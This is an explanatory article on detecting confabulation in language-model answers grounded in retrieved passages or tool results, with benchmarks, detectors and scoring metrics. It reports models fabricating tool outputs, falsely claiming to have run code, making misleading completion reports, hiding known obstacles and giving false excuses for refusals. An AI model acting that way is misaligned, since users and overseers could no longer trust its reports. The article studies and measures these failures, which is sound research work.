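# Detecting where a language model's answer stops following its source and starts inventing

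## What does it mean for an answer to leave its source partway through?

A large language model can answer a question from patterns it learned in training, or from text that a program supplies with the question. Many products rely on supplied text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that match best. In tool use, the model requests data from another program, such as a weather service or an order database, and writes its reply from the result. The supplied text is the model's *source*.

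An answer may follow the source for a sentence and then continue in the same fluent tone with details the source never contained. Most researchers call this hallucination, though that word covers several different faults. *Confabulation* is a narrower term for content that the model generates without support and presents as fact. Some methods for finding where confabulation begins compare the answer with the source. Others examine the model's internal state while it writes, or change the source and check which words of the answer change as a result.

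### A delayed order

Suppose a customer asks about a parcel, and a tool returns this record:

`{"order": "A-4471", "status": "delayed", "new_date": "2026-12-14"}`

The model writes: "Order A-4471 is delayed and should arrive on 14 December because of storms in Memphis."

| Words in the answer | What the source contains | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "A-4471", "delayed" | the same strings | copied |
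| "14 December" | 2026-12-14 | reformatted |
| "should arrive on" | a field named new_date | interpreted |
| "because of storms in Memphis" | nothing | invented |

A span, meaning a run of consecutive tokens in the answer, is *grounded* if the source states or implies its content. Everything up to "December" is grounded, but only barely, because "should arrive on" assumes that new_date is a delivery date and not a new shipping date. The record has no field for a cause or a place, so the last five words have no support. The first of them, "because", is the *onset*, since it introduces the unsupported cause. A stricter reader might start the span at "storms", since "because of" asserts nothing by itself.

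### How a model writes such a sentence

Language models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. "A-4471" probably takes several. At each step the model has a *context*: its instructions, the question, the tool result and the answer so far. From the context it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the chosen token joins the context, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

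p(answer) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

The model therefore also uses its invented words to predict the next one. Once it has written "because of storms in", "Memphis" is an unsurprising continuation, since a major parcel carrier has its main hub there. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) call all tokens after the first in a hallucinated span "conditional".

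Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its *hidden state*. Two kinds of component update it by addition:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

An attention head assigns weights that sum to one across the current position and all earlier ones, then brings over a weighted mix of information from those positions. This can carry "A-4471" from the record into the answer. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of this layer as a key-value memory, in which patterns in the incoming vector act as keys and each match adds a stored vector to the state. After the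 last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into the next-token probabilities.

A model's use of its source and its use of *parametric memory*, what it can recall from its trained weights alone, don't divide neatly between attention heads and feed-forward layers, respectively. Both kinds of component write into the same vector at every layer for every token, whether the model is producing "delayed" or "storms". Attention heads also draw on the question and the model's own earlier words, and they can carry forward something that a feed-forward layer added lower down.

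A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read some property from hidden states. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, train a probe of this form to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory. With other labels, the same formula could learn to predict whether the answer is correct. A probe's score means whatever its training labels meant, and in this field the labels vary a good deal.

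### Truth, support and origin

We can't tell from the record whether storms in Memphis delayed the order, though a storm may well have closed the airport. The source doesn't support the claim, and the claim didn't come from the source. Whether a claim is true, whether the source supports it, and whether it came from the source are separate questions, and their answers can differ.

A statement's truth depends on how the world is. *Support* is a relation between two texts, and a statement has it if the source entails it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a statement's support is therefore the same whichever model wrote it. *Origin*, which many papers call provenance, concerns the process, specifically whether the model produced the statement from the source or from parametric memory.

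| Source and answer | True? | Supported? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record has "delayed"; the answer has "delayed" | yes | yes | source |
| A passage names Berlin as Germany's capital; the model answers "Berlin" without using the passage | yes | yes | memory |
| The record is stale and the parcel has arrived; the answer has "delayed" | no | yes | source |
| The record gives 14 December; the model misreads it as "15 December" | no | no, contradicted | source |
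| The record mentions no city; the answer adds that Memphis is in Tennessee | yes | no | memory |
| A passage claims that water has a smell; the answer calls water odorless | yes | no, contradicted | memory |
| The record gives no cause; the answer blames storms that never happened | no | no | memory |

"Memory" describes the last row only loosely, because the weights hold no facts about this order, just general information about what usually delays parcels. *Free generation* is writing content that does not come from the source, and that content can turn out to be true. If there had been a storm, the phrase would have been a lucky guess.

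The Berlin case comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model that answers from its training and then cites a retrieved passage that agrees meets the first two conditions but not the third. Its answer is identical to one drawn from the passage, so comparing the answer with the source can't distinguish the two. The evidence has to come from the model's internals or from an experiment, such as replacing a value in the passages and asking the question again, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) do in *Cited but Unused*.

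A model that answers from memory will keep giving the old value after the record changes, and readers could not have predicted this from its earlier answers. Whether an answer came from memory or the source therefore matters even when the answer is right and the passage agrees, though it may not matter for a single fact. Using the intended source does not ensure a correct answer either, as the misread date shows and as Brink and colleagues also find.

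Much of the literature conflates these questions, partly because the meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers used it for any span the document did not support, even a true one. Later it spread to false statements in general. The paper describes a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who studies open-ended questions might not.

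This confusion also appears in datasets. The water example is from *FaithBench* (2024), which judges a summary only against its passage. *HalluLens* (2025) also counts the training data as a source, so a false statement may not be labeled a hallucination if the training data contained the same falsehood. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of model answers with the hallucinated words marked by hand, can instead label a true statement a hallucination. If an answer names a local officer whom the passage never mentions, the annotators mark the name even if it may be correct, and add a tag to record that possibility.

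What a score can show depends on the choice of label. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on estimating a model's uncertainty and found that 146 tested their methods on whether answers were correct, while only 11 tested grounding. The methods in those 11 papers typically try to measure whether the model relied on its context, but their evaluations mostly use labels for whether the context supports the answer. A high score on such a test is good evidence that the method tracks support on that data, but much weaker evidence of where the words came from.

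### Why "copying or inventing" is too simple

Grounded text need not repeat the source. "The parcel is running late" can be grounded even though it shares no word with the record. If the context also gives today's date as 5 December, "in nine days" follows by subtraction, though the number nine appears nowhere, and "before Christmas" follows too. "Monday 14 December" is a little harder because working out the weekday requires a calendar as well as the record. Whether to count it as grounded is a matter of convention. In *ToolHACE*, a dataset of answers written from tool results, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) sensibly count paraphrased or reformatted values when they check which values an answer used.

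Copied text can also be wrong. In one RAGTruth example, a passage on pregnancy scans recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model wrote that the user should book between weeks 20 and 32 for the best pictures. Both numbers appear in the passage, so a program that only searched for them would miss the error.

Some of the business records in RAGTruth contain null values, which mean that the information is missing, but models often reported them as "no". Niu and colleagues label these cases as invented content but tag them separately, so that users of the data can decide otherwise. The model was evidently working from the field but drew a conclusion that the field didn't support.

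The same goes for "15 December" in the table above. A model that miscopies a number is still reading the source, not generating freely. Cutting the answer off at "because" removes the storms but leaves the wrong date, which someone has to check against the record. *ContextCite* (2024) makes the related point that a search for text supporting a wrong statement may find nothing, whereas a search for the text that caused it can lead to the fact the model misread.

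The answer alone, though, doesn't always show whether the model misread a date or invented it. RAGTruth and ToolHACE both separate contradictions of the source from unsupported additions, but these categories describe how the answer compares with the source, not how the error arose. A contradiction can come from the model's memory as well as from a copying error.

### The detection task

Given a source and an answer of T tokens, the basic task is to label each token 1 if it belongs to a confabulated span and 0 if it doesn't. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) sets up the problem in nearly this way. The onset is the first 1 in each run of 1s. If every word of the order example were one token, the correct labels would be ten 0s followed by five 1s, with the onset at word eleven.

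In practice, a detector gives each token a score, and a threshold turns the scores into labels, as in the formal definition in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). Some detectors use only the source and the answer, while others also use the model's attention weights, hidden states or token probabilities. A detector that reads the finished answer in both directions can use the later word "Memphis" to help judge "because", but one meant to interrupt the model can use only the words generated so far.

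Most datasets label anything the source doesn't support with a 1, including miscopied dates, so they test for something broader than confabulation. And an answer that leaves out the new delivery date may badly mislead the customer even though it contains no tokens to label.

### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure for token scores is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong token a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

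The order example has five wrong words and ten sound ones, which makes 50 pairs of one wrong word and one sound word. Suppose a detector ranks "of", "storms", "in" and "Memphis" above all the sound words, but ranks "because" below four of them. It ranks 46 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.92. Despite this high score, no threshold can catch the onset, "because", without also flagging four sound words.

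AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the rest raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

Span F1 scores the text a detector marks as wrong. Precision is the share of the marked text that is wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong text that the detector marked. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here on a scale from 0 to 100. The result depends on how overlap is counted. Suppose a detector marks "storms in Memphis" when the annotated span is "because of storms in Memphis". Niu and colleagues count characters. All 17 marked characters are in the annotated span, which has 28, so precision is 100%, recall is 61%, and F1 is 76. Ivanov and colleagues give credit only when the overlap between two spans, divided by their combined extent, reaches 0.75.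 Here it is 0.61, so the prediction counts as one false alarm and one miss, and F1 is 0. Span scores from different datasets are not comparable unless they use the same counting rule.

### Why a label for the whole answer is not enough

A simpler detector would report only whether the answer contains an error. In the order example, the customer-service software would then have to discard the correct status and date along with the invented storms. A detector that finds where the error starts lets the software end the reply after "December" and keep the status and date. Snel and Oh mention real-time filtering and targeted correction among the reasons for working at the token level.

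Errors also tend to be local, which *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) gives as its reason for labelling tokens in long RAG answers. This is consistent with RAGTruth, whose annotators marked 14,289 spans in 7,664 faulty answers, or just under two per answer. Snel and Oh found a median span length of six to eight tokens for the four open-weight models they studied.

Locating an error appears harder than noticing that there is one. Niu and colleagues' best detector, a Llama-2-13B model trained for the purpose, reached an F1 of 78.7 at identifying faulty answers and 52.7 at marking the faulty text. GPT-4-turbo, given only a prompt, scored 63.4 and 28.3 on the same two tasks. These are old models, and the two F1 scores measure different things, so I would not read much into the exact size of the gap.

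Two human annotators showed a similar gap, however. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers but only 78.8% on spans, so some of the difficulty must lie in deciding where a span starts and ends, as with "because" and "storms".

A whole-answer detector can succeed without locating the unsupported text. While building ToolHACE, Ivanov and colleagues noticed that answers with unsupported additions could be identified by length alone, because they were longer than clean ones. They removed this shortcut by pairing such answers with tool results altered to support every word. A detector trained on the uncorrected data could have flagged the order example for its length, without identifying "because" as the point where the unsupported text starts.

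## How often do models report values their tools did not return?

In the order example, the tool worked, but the model added a cause that the record didn't contain. A cruder failure, and one that is easier to count, is reporting a value when the tool supplied no usable one. Two studies from 2026 measured how often this happens, one with tools that return unusable data and the other with tools that never run. Both found rates from zero to more than 40%, and much of the variation comes from the software around the model.

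### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,024 questions about fictional company systems. It covers 16 domains, including banking, flights and medical results, and eight kinds of tool failure, with eight questions for each combination. Every question asks for one exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K or a patient's latest hemoglobin reading. The accounts and patients don't exist, so the model can't recall the value from training.

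The test software forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows further calls on the next two, and then blocks them. Every call returns the same unusable data. Two of the eight failures, a server error and a timeout, come back with the status "error". The other six come back with the status "ok", although the value is missing, garbled, redacted or out of date.

A second model then reads the question, the returned data, the response and the tool's description, and assigns one of four labels. Suppose the balance comes back as `#Zx!!`:

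| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | withholds the value and gives the real reason | the service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances" |
| Hedged | gives a value with a warning | the balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, but may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" |

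To assign the second label, the judging model needs the tool's description, because the excuse is false only if the tool provides balances. Sethi and colleagues call the combined total of fabrications and unfaithful refusals the dishonest rate. The term refers to misstatements in the response, whatever their cause.

The main model was Google's gemini-2.5-flash, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. On the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide, 97 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 21%, because questions in the same domain share a tool and a template.

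The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported that it had failed. Each row below covers 86 questions. The neutral prompt leaves out the instruction to rely on the tool's value.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest, main prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
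| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The overall figure therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of failures. It rises from 14.10% to 18.8% when the two kinds that produce explicit errors are excluded. Sethi and colleagues suggest that developers could convert silent failures into explicit errors before the data reaches the model, which seems sensible, though they have not tested it.

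"Fabrication" also covers two different errors here. A model can invent a balance, or it can *relay* unusable data by reporting that the balance is `#Zx!!`. Reading missing data as zero, as with the null values in RAGTruth, also counts as relaying. Relaying, like miscopying a date, is not free generation. The published rates don't separate inventing from relaying, but they are highest where a string replaces the missing value, which suggests that relaying accounts for a good share of them. The 14.10% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the model invented a value in this test.

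Almost none of these answers carried a warning. The judge labeled only one of 5,111 responses "hedged", so a reader would have noticed almost no change in tone.

Changing the prompt had a smaller effect than changing the status. The overall rate was 10.17% with the neutral prompt and 12.06% with a stricter version of the instruction. Sethi and colleagues also tested the prompts that ship with three agent frameworks (software for connecting models to tools). The rates were 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI, whose prompt most firmly requires a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler single-turn test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. None of the nine frameworks they audited includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

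Three other models, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, ran with only three of the prompts. All three models fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often with the main prompt than with the neutral one. These models are small or older, so their rates may be a poor guide to those of the strongest current models.

Only a small human check supports the labels. One person labeled 30 responses, using the same evidence as the judging model, gemini-2.5-pro. On the questions that counted toward the main result, the two agreed in 17 of 18 cases (94.4%). The judge also found all ten fabrications in the sample. It did badly on the other 336 questions in the benchmark, which ask for something the tool doesn't offer. Refusals that cite the tool's limits are accurate for these questions, but the judge often labeled them unfaithful, and the human annotator rejected all ten such labels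 in the sample. Because of these errors, it was right to exclude those questions from the main result.

### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues' remedy is a short addition to the prompt that requires the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The model must choose FAILED whenever the tool didn't return a usable value. This addition reduced the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

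Two other instructions helped less. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output lowered the rate to 4.51%, and adding a verification instruction to the original one lowered it to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, since a model that has written "FAILED" is unlikely to follow it with a precise balance. But the addition that names this alternative also lists what counts as a failure, including nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The list closely matches the failures in the benchmark, so it may account for some of the improvement.

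The line also lowered the rates when used with the frameworks' own prompts. On the eight domains that Sethi and colleagues had held back from development, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. On the full set of questions, LlamaIndex's rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% and smolagents' from 12.06% to 5.81%.

Software can read the line with a simple pattern match, without access to the model's internals. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge rated more than 99.6% of responses honest. When the model left the line out, 46% to 49% of responses were fabrications, so a missing line is a useful warning. These figures don't include false alarms, because every tool result in the benchmark is unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would look excellent on the benchmark but be useless in deployment.

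The line can't show where an invented detail appears, because it is a single verdict on the retrieval that the model writes before it starts the answer. In the order example, the correct verdict is OK because the tool returned a valid status and date, yet the invented storms would still appear in the answer below it. Even a correct FAILED doesn't guarantee that the text after it is accurate. Sethi and colleagues saw some responses that correctly declared the failure and then gave a false explanation for it.

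### When the tool never ran

A model can also report a result from a tool that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. An answer counted as fabricated if the model had received no tool output but still reported a result or a completed action. Statements of intent, refusals and empty placeholders did not count. The rates ran from 0% to 42.5%:

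| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated (rule) | Fabricated (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

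The rule-based figures are lower bounds because the rule missed about a third of the answers the AI judge flagged. When the rule did flag an answer, the judge nearly always agreed. There are no human labels for this comparison yet. GPT-4o's rate of zero comes from only 50 runs and is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

Gurram took these rates from an experiment that also corrupted one argument of the first tool call. The corruption should have little effect on the fabrication rates, because a model that makes no call has no argument to corrupt.

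Most of these fabrications occurred because Gurram's *harness*, the software that runs the model, had no rule that stopped generation after the model wrote an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai. The model is supposed to stop there so that the harness can execute the action and add the result to the context before the model continues. Without that rule, a model could write the action and a final answer in one completion, before any result existed. The harness checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run without executing the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which proprietary models made no tool call.

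In such an answer, the model had no source to misread. It wrote the action and then invented a temperature because a plausible result was the most likely next text.

Gurram treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular harness. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% under native function calling, where the model issues its request through a dedicated interface. The harness left out the list of parameters each tool accepts, which caused malformed calls. When Gurram supplied that list, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Stopping generation after each action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run, should prevent much of the fabrication.

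Models still differ in how often they invent a result when the harness creates the opportunity. GPT-4.1-mini fabricated one in 28 of its 30 runs without a tool call, whereas GPT-4o-mini did so in only 29 of 120. Simulated tools don't seem to be the reason for the fabrication. In a pilot with four OpenAI models on other tasks, the fabrication rate averaged 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

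Evaluations can miss invented values when they use a common shortcut, which is to mark an answer correct if it shares words with a stored reference text. An invented forecast for the right city can pass because it contains the city's name. Gemini-2.0-Flash passed 63.4% of tasks under this test but only 5.6% under Gurram's own checker, which recomputes what the tools should have returned and compares it with the calls and the answer.

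The argument-corruption experiment produced a different kind of wrong answer. The harness silently changed one value in the model's first request, for example from London to Manchester. When the changed call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Many of those answers presumably matched what the tool returned, such as Manchester's weather for a question about London. Comparing the answer with the tool's output would not reveal this kind of error, so a check would also have to compare the request with the user's question.

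### What OpenAI's system cards measure

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run Python code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. OpenAI now publishes tests for related behavior in its models' system cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two relevant tests. "Coding Deception" counts misleading statements in the model's final message after a coding task, such as false reports of completed actions, verification or access to a tool. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. "Broken Search Tool" gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes search unavailable, and checks whether the model discloses this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

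Both results suggest progress, but neither gives a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misleading statements and ran both tests without the instructions that discourage such statements in its products.

The search test also measures whether a model discloses where its answer came from, which is a separate problem from invention. A model might answer correctly from parametric memory and still fail, because the user would assume the answer came from a search. Such an answer may contain no false tokens, so a detector that marks unsupported words may have nothing to mark except the whole reply.

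Models have not improved on every test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. One of these tests is probably "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The card's overview, as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the models had apparently detected the obstacles they left out.

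This seems to conflict with the near-zero rates that Sethi and colleagues found when a tool returned an explicit error message. The difference may come from the tasks. When a model is asked for one account balance and the lookup fails, it has nothing to report except the failure, but after a long coding job it has other work to describe and can easily leave out a missing file. If so, explicit error messages may be a better safeguard in simple lookups than in long tasks.

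### Where a shift is likely to begin

Some of these failures have no point where the answer switches from grounded text to invention. If the tool call never ran, the only grounded text is whatever the model repeats from the question, and the first value it reports is already invented. The harness's log is then better evidence than the answer, because it shows that no tool ran.

When a tool returns a corrupted or redacted value, the model may repeat it or invent a replacement. If it gives the balance as `#Zx!!`, the answer still follows the source. If it writes a plausible amount instead, the invention starts at the first token of that amount, though the model may have copied everything around it correctly, including the account number.

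When a tool returns a record with a missing field, the model can still copy the other fields. For example, a medical record might contain a patient's identifier and the date of a blood test but no hemoglobin value. The model could report the identifier and date accurately and invent the hemoglobin value in the same sentence.

The hardest case is a request for more detail than the source holds. In the order example, a customer might ask why the parcel is late, and the model might invent a reason in an answer that may otherwise be mostly grounded. Neither Sethi and colleagues' status line nor Gurram's count of answers written without tool output would catch the invented reason.

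## How much can be found by comparing the answer with its source?

Anyone who has the record for order A-4471 can spot the invented storms without knowing which model wrote the answer. A second system can do the same by comparing the answer with the source and marking the words that the source doesn't support. It doesn't need access to the attention weights or hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so it works on answers from any model.

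Such a system is also the baseline for methods that read a model's internals. When the model writes "storms in Memphis", its hidden states carry information about the record and the sentence so far, so a probe could find the error from information that is also in the text. A probe's high score is evidence that the writing model's internals contain something more only if the probe outperforms a good text-only detector on the same data.

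### RAGTruth

Most of the results below come from RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues built it from 2,965 inputs covering three tasks:

| Task | Source | Inputs | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | three retrieved passages about an everyday question | 989 | 29% |
| Data-to-text | a JSON record of a restaurant or nightlife business, with up to three reviews | 1,033 | 69% |
| Summarization | a news article | 943 | 30% |

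Six models answered every input: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. All are now several generations old. GPT-4 made errors in 14% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 66%.

Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each answer and sorted them into four types. A *conflict* contradicts the source, while *baseless information* adds to it, and either can be evident or subtle. In the order example, "15 December" would be an evident conflict, and "because of storms in Memphis" would be evident baseless information. Calling the delay "slight" would probably count as subtle baseless information. Baseless information is much more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

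Some patterns in the data make detection look easier than it is. In question answering and summarization, errors cluster toward the end of answers, so a detector that used only a token's position would beat chance. In data-to-text, so many answers contain an error that flagging every answer would give an answer-level F1 of about 81.

The labels are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotators missed a substantial number of errors, and introduces a corrected version of the test set. Some of the detections counted as false alarms are therefore correct.

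### Matching strings and values

The simplest check extracts the names, numbers and codes from an answer and looks for each one in the source. In the order example, "A-4471" and "delayed" match directly. "14 December" matches only if the program converts dates to a common format. "Memphis" has no match, so the program flags it. It would also flag "15 December", but not the ultrasound error described earlier.

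The check can't reliably find where the invention starts, since it compares only values and the invented part starts with the word "because". If it compared every word, it would flag "because" along with "should" and "arrive", which are also missing from the record but don't belong to the invented part.

A looser kind of matching pairs words by meaning. OTAlign, a word-alignment tool, links each word in the answer to similar words in the source, and words with no match count as unsupported. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) tested it on RAGTruth and reported a span F1 of only 14.9 on question answering and 7.9 on summaries. More than 90% of the text it marked was sound. OTAlign is poorly suited to this task because it is designed for two sentences of similar length, but the result still shows that a faithful answer can contain many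 words with no close match in the source.

### Checking sentences for entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check an answer, software splits it into sentences, uses the model to score how well the source supports each one, and flags those with low scores.

The order example is one sentence. The record gives no cause for the delay, so it doesn't entail the sentence, and a good entailment model would flag all of it, including the correct status and date. To avoid this, a program can first break the sentence into separate claims:

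- Order A-4471 is delayed.
- It should arrive on 14 December.
- Storms in Memphis caused the delay.

Only the last claim fails the entailment check, but the program must still find which words in the answer expressed it. Like any comparison of the answer with its source, the check can't show where a claim came from.

Checkers can do much worse when the source is JSON. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined six human-annotated datasets and tested two sentence-level checkers, MiniCheck and AlignScore. At identifying faulty sentences in summaries, MiniCheck scored an F1 of 0.74 and AlignScore 0.70. On RAGTruth's business records, which are in JSON, their scores fell to 0.49 and 0.29. Huang and Lane suggest that AlignScore had seen no JSON during training, which would also make it a poor choice for checking the order record.

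### Classifying each token

A token classifier gives every word of the answer its own score. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained one on RAGTruth. It works in four steps:

1. Software joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. ModernBERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, computes a hidden state for each token.
3. A final layer turns the hidden state of each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported.
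4. Software merges neighboring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

Training minimizes the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, summed over the answer tokens only:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the annotators marked the token and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability. The final layer resembles a probe, but training adjusts all of ModernBERT, not just that layer.

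Suppose the classifier gives "December" 0.03, "because" 0.41, "of" 0.62 and the last three words more than 0.9. It would mark "of storms in Memphis" and miss the onset by one word.

Other detectors write out a list of unsupported spans. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to reason about the source and the answer before listing them. During training, each attempt earned a reward equal to its span F1, and a larger model often responded to poor attempts with hints that didn't reveal the labels. The finished detector works alone. It has the highest overall score in their comparison on RAGTruth:

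| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Overall span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO (4B) | 63.9 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect-large (0.4B) | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 42.9 |

A detector that reads the language model's internals therefore has to score above about 63 on this test, or above about 59 if it can use no more compute than LettuceDetect, which can process 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU.

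GPT-5 finds more of the labeled text than SOPO, with a recall of 71% against 60%, but its precision is 31%, against 67% for SOPO. Part of the gap in precision may reflect the missing labels, and part may come from training, which teaches a detector what RAGTruth's annotators tended to mark. GPT-5 and o3 are no longer the strongest models, so prompting may now achieve better scores than these.

Trained detectors lose much of their advantage on data they weren't trained on. In Huang and Lane's tests, LettuceDetect beat a prompted GPT-5-mini 0.70 to 0.54 on RAGTruth summaries but lost 0.31 to 0.39 on FaithBench, which also contains summaries. These scores average F1 over individual answers, so they aren't comparable with the pooled scores in the table. A detector appears to get a perfect score for marking nothing in an answer with no unsupported content, which favors detectors that mark little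 on RAGTruth.

The failure is even clearer on code. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) found that LettuceDetect scored 17 on answers from coding assistants, while a new 2-billion-parameter detector trained partly on code scored 60. The new detector scored 57 on RAGTruth and 72 on answers written from tool results. Much of its training data was made by having another model replace a short piece of text in a correct answer, so the exact position of each error is known, but the errors are artificial.

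Detectors have trouble marking where an error starts and ends, even when they notice the right problem. On SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini marked at least part of the text in 75% of the labeled spans. When it marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the annotators'. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely as labeling errors, though no human checked those classifications.

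A token classifier and an entailment model can also work together. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, describes HaluGate, a checker for tool-based answers. In its example, a tool returns 1887–1889 as the Eiffel Tower's construction dates and 330 meters as its height, but the model answers "1950" and "500 meters". The token classifier marks both values, and the entailment model then labels them as contradictions. It would label the Memphis storms "neutral", meaning unsupported but not contradicted. If the source entails a marked span, HaluGate drops it as a false alarm.

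The entailment step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover anything the classifier missed. vLLM reports an F1 of 59% for the classifier alone but no accuracy score for the two steps combined. A single model trained both to find errors and to name their type reached only 21.7%.

### Finding the evidence for each word

A label from LettuceDetect doesn't show which part of the source the detector relied on. Yamada and Arase's own method also links each answer word to the source. It hides a word in the answer and tests whether the source contains something that could fill the gap.

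During training, the method replaces a short span with two mask tokens. ModernBERT then reads the source together with the masked answer. If m₁ and m₂ are the vectors for the masks, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors for two source tokens, the span's confidence is

c = max over i ≤ j of [cos(m₁, dᵢ) + cos(m₂, dⱼ)]

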